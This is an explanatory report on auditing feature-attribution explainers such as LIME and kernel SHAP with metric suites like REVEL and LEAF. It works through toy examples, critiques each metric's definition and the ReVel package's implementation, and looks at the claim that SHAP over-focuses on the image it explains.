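# Auditing explanation methods with suites of evaluation metrics

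## What is an explainer, and why audit several at once?

An explainer is a method that takes a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model and assigns each part of the input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that prediction. In a loan application, the parts might be income, age and outstanding debt; in a photograph, they are usually regions of the picture. People want explainers because the models that predict best, including deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to read. Such a model is called a black box, usually written f, because one can do little more than feed it an input and look at the output.

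The two best-known explainers are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Given the same model and input, they can produce different attributions, and there is usually no known correct answer to check them against. Auditors therefore compute a suite of metrics, each for a different property, on explanations from several explainers, and use the pattern of scores to look for the explainers' weaknesses.

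### Local linear explanations

LIME and SHAP both explain by imitation. Around the explained instance, the one input x whose prediction somebody wants to understand, they build a simple function g that behaves like f, and they present the coefficients of g as the explanation. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, write this function as

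g(x) = Ax + B.

If the input has F features and the model chooses among C classes, A holds F × C numbers. The entry aᵢⱼ is the effect of feature i on the output for class j, and B adds a constant for each class. Lundberg and Lee write the same thing for one output at a time as g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ. Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is the feature's attribution.

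To find the coefficients, the explainer makes altered copies of x, runs the black box on each copy, and chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. These copies form the neighbourhood of x. The procedure is ordinary weighted least squares, and π(z) is the weight that copy z carries in the fit. If f were itself linear, the weights would hardly matter, since one g would fit every copy. A neural network is not linear. Some copies will fit badly whatever g one picks, and the weights settle which ones.

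### LIME on a photograph

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 50,176 pixels. Computing an attribution for each one would take far too many runs of the model, and a single pixel means nothing to a person, so explainers group pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used superpixels, connected regions of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. Sevillano-García and colleagues cut the image into equal squares, and an 8 by 8 grid gives 64 patches. Each patch is then a binary feature, where 1 leaves the patch unchanged and 0 paints it grey. LIME then works as follows.

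1. Draw a random row of 64 ones and zeros, and paint grey every patch that has a zero.
2. Run the black box on the altered picture and record its output, say the probability it assigns to "Labrador".
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. The REVEL experiments used between 100 and 800 altered pictures for each explanation.
4. Give each altered picture a weight according to how close it is to the original.
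5. Fit g to the recorded outputs by weighted regression.
6. Read the 64 coefficients. A large positive one belongs to a patch whose presence raises the probability of "Labrador".

Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on the predictions of Google's image network Inception for one photograph. The network's top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The superpixels with positive weight for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

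The weight in step 4 comes from a kernel, a function that turns distance into weight:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. *GLIME* (2023), a later variant of LIME, measures the distance on the switches, so D² is the number of grey patches. With σ = 4, a picture with one grey patch has weight 0.94, one with 16 grey patches has weight 0.37, and the completely grey picture has weight 0.02. With σ = 2, a picture with 16 grey patches has a weight of only 0.02. Under LIME, a patch is therefore important if switching it off changes the output while most of the picture is still there.

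Several choices in this procedure have no obviously right setting. For the kernel width, Sevillano-García and colleagues tried every whole number from 2 to 8, whereas LIME's image software defaults to 0.25, according to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024). Neither figure means much without knowing the distance function. Switched-off superpixels need not be painted grey, either. By default the software fills each one with that superpixel's mean colour, as *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes, and a user can choose black instead. For the regression, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a small number of features (ten for the guitar picture) and then fitted only those, whereas the software defaults to ridge regression, which keeps all the features and penalises large coefficients. Whatever the settings, switching patches on and off cannot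 explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which patch coefficients cannot reveal because no particular patch is responsible for the label.

### SHAP and its kernel

SHAP takes its definition of importance from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Start from the average prediction, the best guess about the output when one knows nothing about the input. Reveal the features one at a time and note how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of the move depends on what one has revealed already, so average it over every possible order. For feature i this gives

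φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where M is the number of features, S runs over all the sets of features that leave out i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

Every order starts at the average prediction and ends at the actual one, so the steps in each order, and therefore SHAP's attributions, sum exactly to the actual prediction minus the average. This means that g agrees with f at the explained instance, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. LIME does not guarantee it. Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. Missingness requires that an absent feature receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes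 more.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof establishes a unique solution only once someone has defined the model's output for each partial set of features, and that this choice has its own consequences. For example, an image network cannot run on a picture with missing patches, so they have to be filled with something. If they are filled with grey, the starting point is the network's output for an all-grey picture, which may be far from its average output over real photographs.

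Computing Shapley values from the formula takes a run of the black box for every set of features, which for 64 patches means 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs. Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way round this. They showed that LIME's own procedure yields the Shapley values if one drops the penalty on coefficients and uses a particular kernel:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of patches still visible. The formula divides by zero for the untouched picture and for the fully grey one. Their weight is infinite, which in practice means that g has to pass through both points exactly. Between them the weights form a deep trough. With 64 patches, a picture with one grey patch has weight 1/64, and so has a picture with one visible patch; any particular half-grey picture has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. There are a great many half-grey pictures, but even taken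 together they carry only a sixteenth of the weight of the pictures with a single grey patch.

In practice, kernel SHAP uses a sample of the possible pictures, and its results approach the true Shapley values only as the sample approaches all 2⁶⁴ of them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes this for the general case. Implementations also differ in how they treat the two infinite weights. Lundberg and Lee solve for them algebraically beforehand. Sevillano-García and colleagues describe a ridge regression on sampled pictures, as in LIME, which is not guaranteed to pass through any point exactly. An implementation may therefore only approximate local accuracy, even though it is part of SHAP's definition.

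In SHAP, then, a feature is important if it moves the prediction away from a background. The difference from a local slope is clearest when the black box is linear. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are also independent, SHAP gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's weight for that feature. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets zero for income, however large the model's weight for income is.

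### Two answers to one small problem

Lundberg and Lee used a toy model small enough to work out by hand. It computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if the patient has just one of them, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. The explanations in the table are for a patient with both. For each of the four combinations of symptoms, the table gives the true score next to the value of g from SHAP, from LIME with σ = 1, and from LIME with a kernel so wide that all the combinations count equally. Both LIME fits have no penalty on coefficients.

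| | True score | SHAP | LIME, σ = 1 | LIME, very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms (the explained instance) | 2 | 2 | 2.58 | 4 |
| One symptom | 5 | 1 | 3.43 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4.28 | 2 |
| Attribution of each symptom | | +1 | −0.85 | +1 |

SHAP assigns each symptom +1, while LIME with a narrow kernel assigns each −0.85. The signs are opposite, but both results are correct because the methods make different comparisons. SHAP compares this patient, whose score is 2, with a healthy patient, whose score is 0, and splits the difference between the two symptoms. Narrow LIME measures the effect of changes close to the input. Removing only the cough raises this patient's score from 2 to 5, so near this input each symptom lowers the score. Widening LIME's kernel alone changes its value from −0.85 to +1.

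Lundberg and Lee put the problem to 30 people on a crowdworking site, whose answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is some evidence about what people mean when they ask for credit to be divided, but it does not make −0.85 a false description of how the model behaves near this patient.

### Why looking right is not enough

In the sickness example, we can see the whole model and still disagree about the sign of the explanation. Checking an explanation of a neural network is harder. We would need a correct explanation to compare it with, which requires knowing the model's internal reasoning, and we use explainers because we lack that knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by explaining models that people can read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features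 mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. We have no such list of features for the neural networks that people want explained.

Whether an explanation looks sensible is a poor test of it, because an accurate explanation of a flawed model can look wrong. Another experiment from the same paper shows this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. After the students had seen LIME's explanations, 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanation that changed their minds highlights the background and passes over the animal. Anyone who graded explanations by how sensible they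 look would have marked it down, even though it correctly showed what the classifier was using.

An explanation can also look right without being faithful to the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the bird in a picture. A sound model with a faithful explanation would produce this heatmap, but so might a flawed model with an unfaithful explanation that happens to highlight the bird. The viewer cannot tell which from the heatmap alone. The review distinguishes plausibility to a person from faithfulness to the model.

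"Audit" can also mean inspecting a model through its explanations, as people did in the husky experiment. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) reports that regulators see interpretable machine learning this way, as a method for checking algorithms for safety and fairness. Such a check assumes that the explanations are faithful. If they may not be, a strange explanation could be the fault of either the model or the explainer, a problem that *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) raises at the start of its survey of evaluation software. An audit of explainers checks whether the explanation matches the model, however good or bad the model is, so the snow heatmap should do well even though the snow detector is useless.

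### From one metric to a suite

If an auditor of the sickness model measured only the error of g at the explained instance, SHAP would look better, with an error of 0 against 0.58 for narrow LIME. If the auditor measured only the error after the loss of one symptom, LIME would look better, with 1.57 against 4. The auditor needs both metrics to see that SHAP's g fits the patient perfectly but fits poorly once a symptom is removed. This report uses the term over-focus for a good fit at the instance with a poor fit around it, and Sevillano-García and colleagues concluded that SHAP over-focuses on images. With neither symptom present, however, SHAP is exact by construction and LIME is off by 4.28, so the auditor also has to choose, and defend, which points away from the instance to test.

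Other properties also conflict. An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative about the model. Chen and colleagues describe a tension between faithfulness and simplicity, because a short explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out. A single score, however well designed, cannot show how much of one property an explainer trades for another.

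Most metrics fall into a few families. Faithfulness metrics compare the explanation with what the black box does. Robustness metrics measure whether explanations stay the same when they should. Complexity metrics measure how much a person has to take in. Chen and colleagues add homogeneity, or equal faithfulness across subgroups of people. The REVEL suite has five metrics, of which three measure faithfulness at different distances from the explained instance, one measures conciseness and one measures robustness.

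The number of metrics on offer is large. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, read 866 of them in full, and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They counted more than 400 metrics and merged those that measured the same thing in similar ways, which left 41 groups. They sorted the groups by seven properties:

- parsimony, or brevity;
- plausibility to people;
- coverage, whether every prediction gets an explanation;
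- fidelity, their word for faithfulness;
- continuity, similar explanations for similar inputs;
- consistency, similar explanations on repeated runs;
- efficiency.

Fidelity gets by far the most attention, with 18 groups measuring it directly and 3 in part. Plausibility has 12, consistency and coverage have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. Of the 41 groups, 32 address only one property, which is a good reason to use a suite, since anyone who picks a single metric will most likely learn about only one property. Even with so many groups measuring fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues found no universally accepted way to quantify it.

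Chen and colleagues complain that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, they define "robustness" as stability under tiny changes to the input, while Sevillano-García and colleagues use it for agreement between repeated explanations of the same input, which any explainer without a random component achieves automatically. Software doesn't resolve the inconsistency, since Le and colleagues found 86 implementations of metrics across 17 toolkits, and the results were not comparable between toolkits.

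Few metrics have a threshold above which an explanation counts as good, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine several scores into one. They advise practitioners to use several complementary metrics, vary the settings within reason, and compare the scores with those of a naive or random explanation.

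## What does each metric in a suite measure, and what do the scores show together?

Before REVEL, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) introduced a suite called LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework) in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. LEAF evaluates explanations of models with a single output, such as a patient's probability of heart disease. Sevillano-García and colleagues designed REVEL to also work for classifiers with many classes. Each of REVEL's five metrics has a counterpart in LEAF, and they justify each one by criticizing its counterpart. Some of these criticisms are valid, but REVEL's definitions have faults too, and in several places the formulas in the REVEL paper differ from what ReVel, the suite's Python package, computes.

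The metrics are easier to compare on a constructed example, a picture with three patches. The black box gives the class "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of patches 1 and 2 is visible and 0 if both are grey, perhaps because each shows a dog. Patch 3 makes no difference. All three patches are visible in x, the explained instance.

Exact Shapley values split the credit between the two useful patches, so g = 0.45z₁ + 0.45z₂. Another explainer might fit g only to x and to the three copies with one grey patch. The black box returns 0.9 on all four pictures, so this explainer returns g = 0.9 everywhere, with an attribution of zero for every patch. We call this the flat explanation.

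| Grey patches | f | g, Shapley | g, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (x) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patch 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Patch 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Patch 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patches 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

No linear g can fit this black box exactly. For any linear g, the values with both useful patches visible and with neither visible must add up to the same total as the two values with only one visible. For f, the first total is 0.9 and the second is 1.8, so the errors on these four pictures add up to at least 0.9. The choice of explainer affects only how this minimum error is distributed among the pictures. The Shapley explanation has an error of 0.45 on each picture that lacks one useful patch, while the flat explanation has an error of 0.9 on the picture that lacks both and none on the other three.

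### Local concordance

Local concordance is the agreement between g and f at the explained instance:

1 − |f(x) − g(x)| / C.

Here f(x) and g(x) are lists of class probabilities, the bars stand for a distance between two lists, and C is the largest possible distance, reached when the two lists give probability 1 to different classes. The score runs from 0 to 1. With two classes, it is 1 minus the absolute difference between f(x) and g(x) in the probability of either class. Both explanations in the example score 1.

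A linear function can return numbers below 0 or above 1, which are not probabilities. REVEL avoids this by fitting g to the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities with a function called softmax. It then applies softmax to the output of g. The example skips this conversion and treats the output of g as a probability.

LEAF's version is max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|) for a single output, a function that Amparore and colleagues call the hinge loss. Sevillano-García and colleagues object that the function is not smooth and that the largest possible error is not the only one to score 0. If f(x) is 0.9, for instance, then g(x) = −0.1 and g(x) = −5 both score 0. The objection is correct, but it matters only when g leaves the range of probabilities. Inside that range the two suites give identical scores on a two-class problem, so it is the softmax step that cures the fault.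 (REVEL's formula isn't perfectly smooth either, since a distance has a kink where the error is zero.)

REVEL's concordance scores the complete g, but people often see only the K largest attributions. Amparore and colleagues therefore drop the rest before they compute LEAF's concordance. SHAP's guarantee of agreement at x no longer holds after this step. Keeping only one patch of the Shapley explanation above lowers g(x) to 0.45 and concordance to 0.55.

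Sevillano-García and colleagues consider a score close to 1 very important, because otherwise the explanation does not describe what happens at x. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a high score is very weak evidence about the attributions. Whatever coefficients g has, one can choose its constant term so that g(x) equals f(x), and the flat explanation scores 1 with no attributions. The test in the package is slightly harder than the formula suggests, because the code in ReVel's *Local Linear Explanations* leaves the unaltered picture out of the fit. This means g has to predict f(x) from altered copies alone, and even SHAP is not guaranteed to score 1.

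### Local fidelity

Local fidelity is the average of the same score over the neighbourhood N(x):

(1 / |N(x)|) · Σ [ 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C ],

where the sum runs over the altered copies z in N(x). It too runs from 0 to 1. The formula accepts any set of copies, and a great deal depends on which ones the auditor supplies. ReVel uses the copies with exactly one grey patch, so an 8 by 8 grid gives 64 of them. In the example there are three, on which the Shapley explanation scores 0.55, 0.55 and 1, an average of 0.70. The flat explanation scores 1.

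LEAF uses the F1 score, which compares class labels instead of probabilities. F1 is 2T / (2T + D), where T is the number of copies that both f and g put in the positive class and D is the number on which they disagree. With a threshold of 0.5, the Shapley explanation has T = 1 and D = 2, so its F1 score is 0.5.

Sevillano-García and colleagues raise two objections to F1. First, labels exaggerate small differences near the threshold. If f gives 0.51 and g gives 0.49, F1 counts an error although g has imitated the black box almost perfectly, which is a good reason to prefer probabilities. Second, most copies of x belong to the same class as x, so the comparison is unbalanced. Suppose f gives 0.9 on 95 of 100 copies and 0.1 on the other five. If g gives 0.9 on every copy, its F1 is 0.97 when the majority class is treated as positive. When the other class is treated as positive, its F1 is 0,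 because g never predicts that class.

They conclude that such neighbourhoods are not a problem for REVEL's average. The average doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, but the flat g still scores 0.96, even though it misses every copy on which the probabilities change. The same may well happen with a photograph cut into 64 patches, since losing one patch often changes little. If greying a patch moved the probabilities by 0.02 on average, an explanation without any attributions would have a fidelity of 0.98. A fidelity score therefore means little without a flat g's score on the same copies for comparison. A finer grid also raises the score, because each patch is then a smaller part of the picture, an effect that Sevillano-García and colleagues acknowledge.

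The two suites also define "local" very differently. LEAF measures fidelity over a wide region, while ReVel covers only the smallest changes that the grid allows. LEAF makes its copies by adding random noise to every feature, with the same spread that the feature has in the whole training set. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, about a third of the copies will differ from the patient's age by more than 15 years. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2021), which reproduces the reports on LEAF, the paper's academic editor questions the standard deviation and says that surely it could not be the one for the training data, but the published paper confirms that it is.

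Amparore and colleagues also caution that their fidelity metric may favour LIME, because LIME chooses g to minimise error on this same kind of neighbourhood. They add that a low score may mean either that g is a poor fit or that x lies near a curved boundary between classes that no linear g could follow. One of the referees added that random copies may look unlike any real data, in which case it is unclear why g's performance on them matters. The same question arises for grey patches.

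Scoring an explainer on the nearest copies is fair only if the explainer was optimized to fit them. The kernel in ReVel's LIME code has the wrong sign. The documentation gives the usual formula, in which weight falls with distance, but the code computes exp(+distance/σ). With σ = 4, a copy with one grey patch gets weight 1.28 and a copy with 16 grey patches gets 2.72, so fidelity is measured on the copies that individually counted least in the fit. The documentation says these explainers are the ones used in the REVEL paper, but the code may have changed since publication.

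### Prescriptivity

Suppose somebody believes an explanation and acts on it, by greying the patches that supposedly produced the prediction. Prescriptivity measures how well g predicts the result. One greys the most important positive patch for the predicted class, then the next, and so on until g predicts a different class. If x′ is the picture at that point, the score is

1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C.

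For the Shapley explanation, greying patch 1 alone is enough to take g below one half, from 0.9 to 0.45, while f stays at 0.9. Prescriptivity is 0.55.

The score is middling even though the explanation predicted a change of class that did not happen. This is because g has only just crossed one half at x′, so with two classes its error can't be much more than one half. Even if f had been completely certain of "dog", the score would have been 0.45. LEAF allows for this by finding the nearest point to x at which g equals one half and dividing the error there by one half, the largest error possible. If f were 0.9 at such a point, LEAF's score would be 0.2.

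LEAF finds its point by changing feature values continuously, for example by lowering a patient's blood pressure. The paper's formula for the change in feature i is hᵢ = (½ − g(x)) · wᵢ⁻¹, where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient in g. This gives the nearest point where g equals ½ only if wᵢ⁻¹ means the i-th entry of the pseudoinverse of the whole list of coefficients, which is wᵢ / Σw². A reimplementation that uses the ordinary reciprocal changes g by K times the required amount, where K is the number of features in the explanation.

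Sevillano-García and colleagues object that LEAF's continuous changes make no sense for pictures, where a patch is either visible or grey. They also object to its fixed threshold, because with three or more classes "dog" can fall to 0.5 and remain the prediction, since the other classes share the rest. Both objections are sound, and REVEL addresses them by stopping when the predicted class changes. (A referee had already pointed out that LEAF assumed a threshold of one half and a single output, but expected the generalisation to be easy.) Their third objection is that it is unclear whether LEAF gives a score of 0 only to the worst disagreement or to any disagreement. I think this objection is mistaken. At LEAF's point g equals the threshold, and the error is divided by the largest possible error, so the score is 0 exactly when f is as far from the threshold as a probability can be.

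REVEL's formula for prescriptivity has no value when g never changes class. This happens with the flat explanation, which gives 0.9 for "dog" whichever patches are greyed, and a strong ridge penalty can also keep g from changing class. In such cases, ReVel greys patches until none are left and scores the empty picture. There f is 0 and the flat g is 0.9, so prescriptivity is 0.10. (It is already 0.10 once patches 1 and 2 are grey.) This is a sensible penalty, but it comes from a different test than the Shapley explanation's 0.55, which was scored on a picture with one grey patch. Discarding the undefined cases would be worse, because the flat explanation would then have two perfect scores and no bad one. It would be better to report how often g fails to change class as a separate number.

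The order in which patches disappear depends on REVEL's measure of importance, which combines a patch's effect on the logits with its effect on the probabilities. These two effects can have opposite signs. Sevillano-García and colleagues give an example where altering one feature changes the logits of three classes from (5, 3, −2) to (2.5, 1.5, −1). The second class's logit halves, but its probability rises from 12% to 26%. (The paper gives the initial probability as 4.73%, which is an arithmetic error.) REVEL takes the geometric mean of the two effects and keeps the sign of the effect on the logit.

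Greying patches in this order doesn't always lead to the nearest change of class, although the paper describes x′ that way. Suppose patch A adds 10 to the logit for "dog" and 9 to the logit for "wolf", patch B adds 2 to "dog" and nothing to "wolf", and "wolf" has a constant of 1.5. REVEL greys A first because its importance is larger, but "dog" still wins by 2 to 1.5. REVEL then has to grey B as well, although greying B alone would have changed the class.

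ReVel starts from the class that f predicts for x, not the one that g predicts. If the two already differ, the code greys one patch and stops, so the score doesn't measure a change of class. Once the code runs out of positive patches, it greys the negative ones, which pushes g back towards the starting class.

### Conciseness

Conciseness describes the explanation alone and involves no comparison with the black box. In LEAF it is a setting: the user picks a number K, and the explanation keeps K features. Sevillano-García and colleagues reply that this is a constraint and not a metric, and that it prevents an explainer from using many features for one prediction and few for another. They propose instead

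(1 / (F − 1)) · Σ (1 − |vᵢ|₁),

where F is the number of features. To get |vᵢ|₁, one divides every importance by the largest in the explanation, ignores the signs, and adds up the results for feature i over all the classes. According to the paper, the score is 1 if one feature has all the importance and 0 if every feature has an importance of 1.

The stated range is correct for a single output. The Shapley explanation has scaled importances of 1, 1 and 0, so its conciseness is (0 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. But "dog" has a complementary class, "no dog", for which the attributions are −0.45, −0.45 and 0. Adding the scaled importances over both classes gives 2, 2 and 0, so conciseness becomes (−1 − 1 + 1)/2 = −0.5, which is outside the range. With ten classes and 64 patches that all matter equally for every class, it would be about −9.1. The journal version of the paper states that the limits hold for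 any number of classes, but Sevillano-García and colleagues did not change the formula from the preprint.

ReVel avoids this problem by computing one overall importance for each patch and dividing by the largest of these before averaging, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The example again scores 0.5. Implementing the metric from the paper and using the package will therefore give different scores for the same explanation.

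The package's score is 1 minus the average importance of the other patches relative to the top one, so very different explanations can tie. An explanation with eight equally important patches and 56 irrelevant ones scores 0.89. So does one with a single dominant patch and 63 others at a ninth of its importance, though a person could remember the first explanation and not the second. The score is undefined for the flat explanation because calculating it would mean dividing by the largest importance, which is zero.

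Conciseness has no target value. Sevillano-García and colleagues suggest that an explanation of an image should ideally dismiss much of the image, but not attribute the whole prediction to one pixel. If a black-box model uses the whole image, a faithful explanation should get a low conciseness score.

### Robustness

LIME and sampled SHAP draw their altered copies at random, so a second run on the same input can give a different explanation. LEAF, by Amparore and colleagues, measures this with reiteration similarity. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features that appear in both explanations by the number that appear in either, then averages the results over all pairs. If two explanations have four features each and share three of them, they score 3/5.

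This metric counts features and ignores the weights the explanations give them. If the explanation from one run has income, age, debt and savings all raising the probability of a loan, and the explanation from the next has all four lowering it, the similarity is 1. Sevillano-García and colleagues object that the metric ignores sign and treats important and marginal features equally. According to PeerJ's record of the review, a referee made a similar complaint before publication, calling it a severe limitation that explanations with opposite rankings could score as stable. The referee suggested a measure of overlap that takes rank into account. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that their metric ignores weights, and mention such refinements without adopting them.

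LEAF's measure has another weakness when K is large. Any two selections of eight features out of ten share at least six, so their similarity is never below 0.6. Amparore and colleagues used this combination in one of their tests.

REVEL compares the full tables of importances by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two explanations are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A second version also multiplies by the ratio of the smaller magnitude to the larger, to distinguish weak explanations from strong ones. The formula printed in the paper does not always do this, because it first scales each explanation so that its largest importance is 1. If one explanation is exactly ten times another, scaling makes them identical. The package omits the scaling and gives this pair a score of 0.1.

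A negative score is supposed to indicate that an explainer's runs contradict each other, but ReVel cannot produce one with its default of five runs. The code averages similarity over 15 pairs, and five of these pair an explanation with itself, which always scores 1. If the average similarity between different runs were 0, the package would report 0.33. Five explanations cannot all be opposite to one another, so their average similarity cannot fall below −0.25, which the package would report as 0.17.

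Even a correctly computed score of 1 is no evidence that an explanation is right, since every deterministic explainer gets it, including one that always blames the top left patch. (One that gave every patch zero would have no score, because cosine similarity is undefined for a list of zeros.)

### Reading the scores together

Local concordance, local fidelity and prescriptivity check the same kind of agreement at increasing distances from x: at the picture itself, with one patch grey, and with enough patches grey for g to change its prediction. The distances can coincide, as they do for the Shapley explanation above, where greying one patch already changes the class. With LEAF's wide neighbourhood, the order can reverse. But the distances usually do increase in this order for REVEL on a picture with many patches, which makes the scores more informative together than any one of them alone.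 The table lists what each pattern of scores suggests and another possible cause that an auditor would have to rule out.

| Pattern of scores | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance, fidelity and prescriptivity all high | g follows f from x out to the change of class | f hardly responds to grey patches, so a flat g would do as well |
| Concordance high, fidelity and prescriptivity low | Over-focus: g fits x and little else | f is too curved around x for any linear g |
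| Concordance and fidelity high, prescriptivity low | g is good for small changes only | g is nearly flat and never changes class |
| Concordance low, fidelity and prescriptivity high | g captures the general trend and misses x | x is unusual compared with its own altered copies |
| All three low | g does not describe f | Too few altered copies, or a fault in the code |
| Robustness high, fidelity low | The explainer repeats the same error, and more samples will not help | Robustness is high only because the explainer is deterministic |
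| Robustness low, fidelity high | Different attributions fit f about equally well | The tested copies are too close to x to tell them apart |
| Conciseness high, prescriptivity low | The explanation leaves out patches that matter | One very large attribution makes the rest look small |

Concordance, fidelity and prescriptivity need a common scale before they can be compared. A referee raised this about LEAF, asking whether an explanation can be said to do better at the boundary than near x when prescriptivity measures a distance and fidelity is an F1 score. REVEL's formulas use the same distance for all three scores, but the package's default distance for concordance differs from the one for fidelity and prescriptivity. Suppose there are five classes, and g gives the leading class 0.4 too little and each of the others 0.1 too much. This error gives a concordance of 0.60 at x, while the same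 error on every altered copy gives a fidelity of 0.68. A small gap between the two scores may therefore come only from the different distances, so an auditor looking for over-focus should set the same distance for both.

The three-patch example shows the limits of these patterns. The Shapley explanation scores 1, 0.70 and 0.55, which is the pattern of over-focus, but it correctly identifies the two patches that matter and is exactly right about the picture in which both are grey. The flat explanation scores 1, 1 and 0.10, and assigns no importance to any patch. As with the sickness score, which explanation is better depends on the question. The flat one is better for predicting the effect of losing a single patch, and the Shapley values are better for locating the dogs. A better explainer could not have avoided this problem, because both explanations already have the smallest total error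 that a linear g can achieve on the four combinations of patches 1 and 2. With a real network, one can check for this by fitting a linear g directly to all the pictures used in the test. If that g also scores badly, the low scores are not evidence against the particular explainer.

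## Does SHAP focus too much on the instance it explains?

Sevillano-García and colleagues tried out REVEL by comparing LIME and SHAP on four image datasets. They concluded that SHAP "focuses too much on the example to be explained" and that LIME generalises better. Both their November 2022 preprint and the June 2023 journal version draw this conclusion. The preprint presents the results only as charts, and the journal version adds significance tests. Neither version has a table of average scores, so the p-values are the only exact results of the comparison, and several of them fit the conclusion badly.

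### The networks and the pictures

The black box was EfficientNet-B2, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. For each dataset, Sevillano-García and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the training pictures, trained the network for another 100 passes through the rest, and kept the version that did best on the pictures they had set aside.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Original size in pixels | Test accuracy |
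|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of a wider range of things | 100 | 32 × 32 | 81.84% |
| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing | 10 | 28 × 28 | 94.25% |
| EMNIST (balanced) | Handwritten letters and digits | 47 | 28 × 28 | 90.66% |

They enlarged the original pictures seven or eight times, to 224 by 224 pixels. In an 8 by 8 grid, each patch covers 28 by 28 pixels of the enlarged picture but only 4 by 4 pixels of an original CIFAR photograph. They removed a patch by painting it mid-grey, which hides some detail in a photograph. But FashionMNIST and EMNIST pictures have black backgrounds, so greying an empty corner adds a new square to the picture.

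Each explainer produced five explanations of every picture. In ReVEL's documentation, *Obtaining an explanation* gives example scores for one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, which the network classifies as "dog" with a probability of 93%. With 50 queries (runs of the black box) per explanation, three explanations scored 0.88 to 0.93 for concordance, 0.92 to 0.93 for fidelity and 0.89 to 0.92 for prescriptivity. Four more explanations of the same picture, with the same settings, had similar fidelity, but one scored 0.59 for prescriptivity and the other three scored 0.82. The example reads its explainer from a settings file, so these scores may be for either LIME or SHAP.

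### How patches and queries affect LIME

Before the main comparison, Sevillano-García and colleagues ran two studies of LIME alone. In the first, they varied the grid from 6 by 6 (36 patches) to 12 by 12 (144 patches). More patches raised concordance and fidelity but lowered prescriptivity and robustness. Conciseness dipped at 64 patches and then rose.

The article attributes the higher concordance to the larger number of coefficients, which lets g fit more closely. Fidelity rises partly because a finer grid brings both the test pictures and the pictures on which LIME fits g closer to the original. For each altered picture, the article's version of LIME draws a number from an exponential distribution with mean σ, rounds it down, and greys that many patches at random. With σ = 4, it greys 3.5 patches on average, which is 10% of the picture in the coarsest grid, 5.5% with 64 patches and 2.4%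 in the finest. Because the study changed the size of the neighbourhood along with the number of patches, it cannot show which of the two was responsible.

This may also explain the fall in prescriptivity, which Sevillano-García and colleagues attribute to the larger number of patches that must be removed before the class changes. Suppose a quarter of the picture must be greyed out before g predicts another class. That is 9 patches in the coarsest grid and 36 in the finest. With σ = 4, about one altered picture in ten has at least 9 grey patches, but only about one in 8,000 has at least 36. Since there are at most 800 queries, g would have to predict the output in the finest grid for a picture unlike any it was fitted to. An auditor could separate the two effects by increasing σ in proportion to the number of patches.

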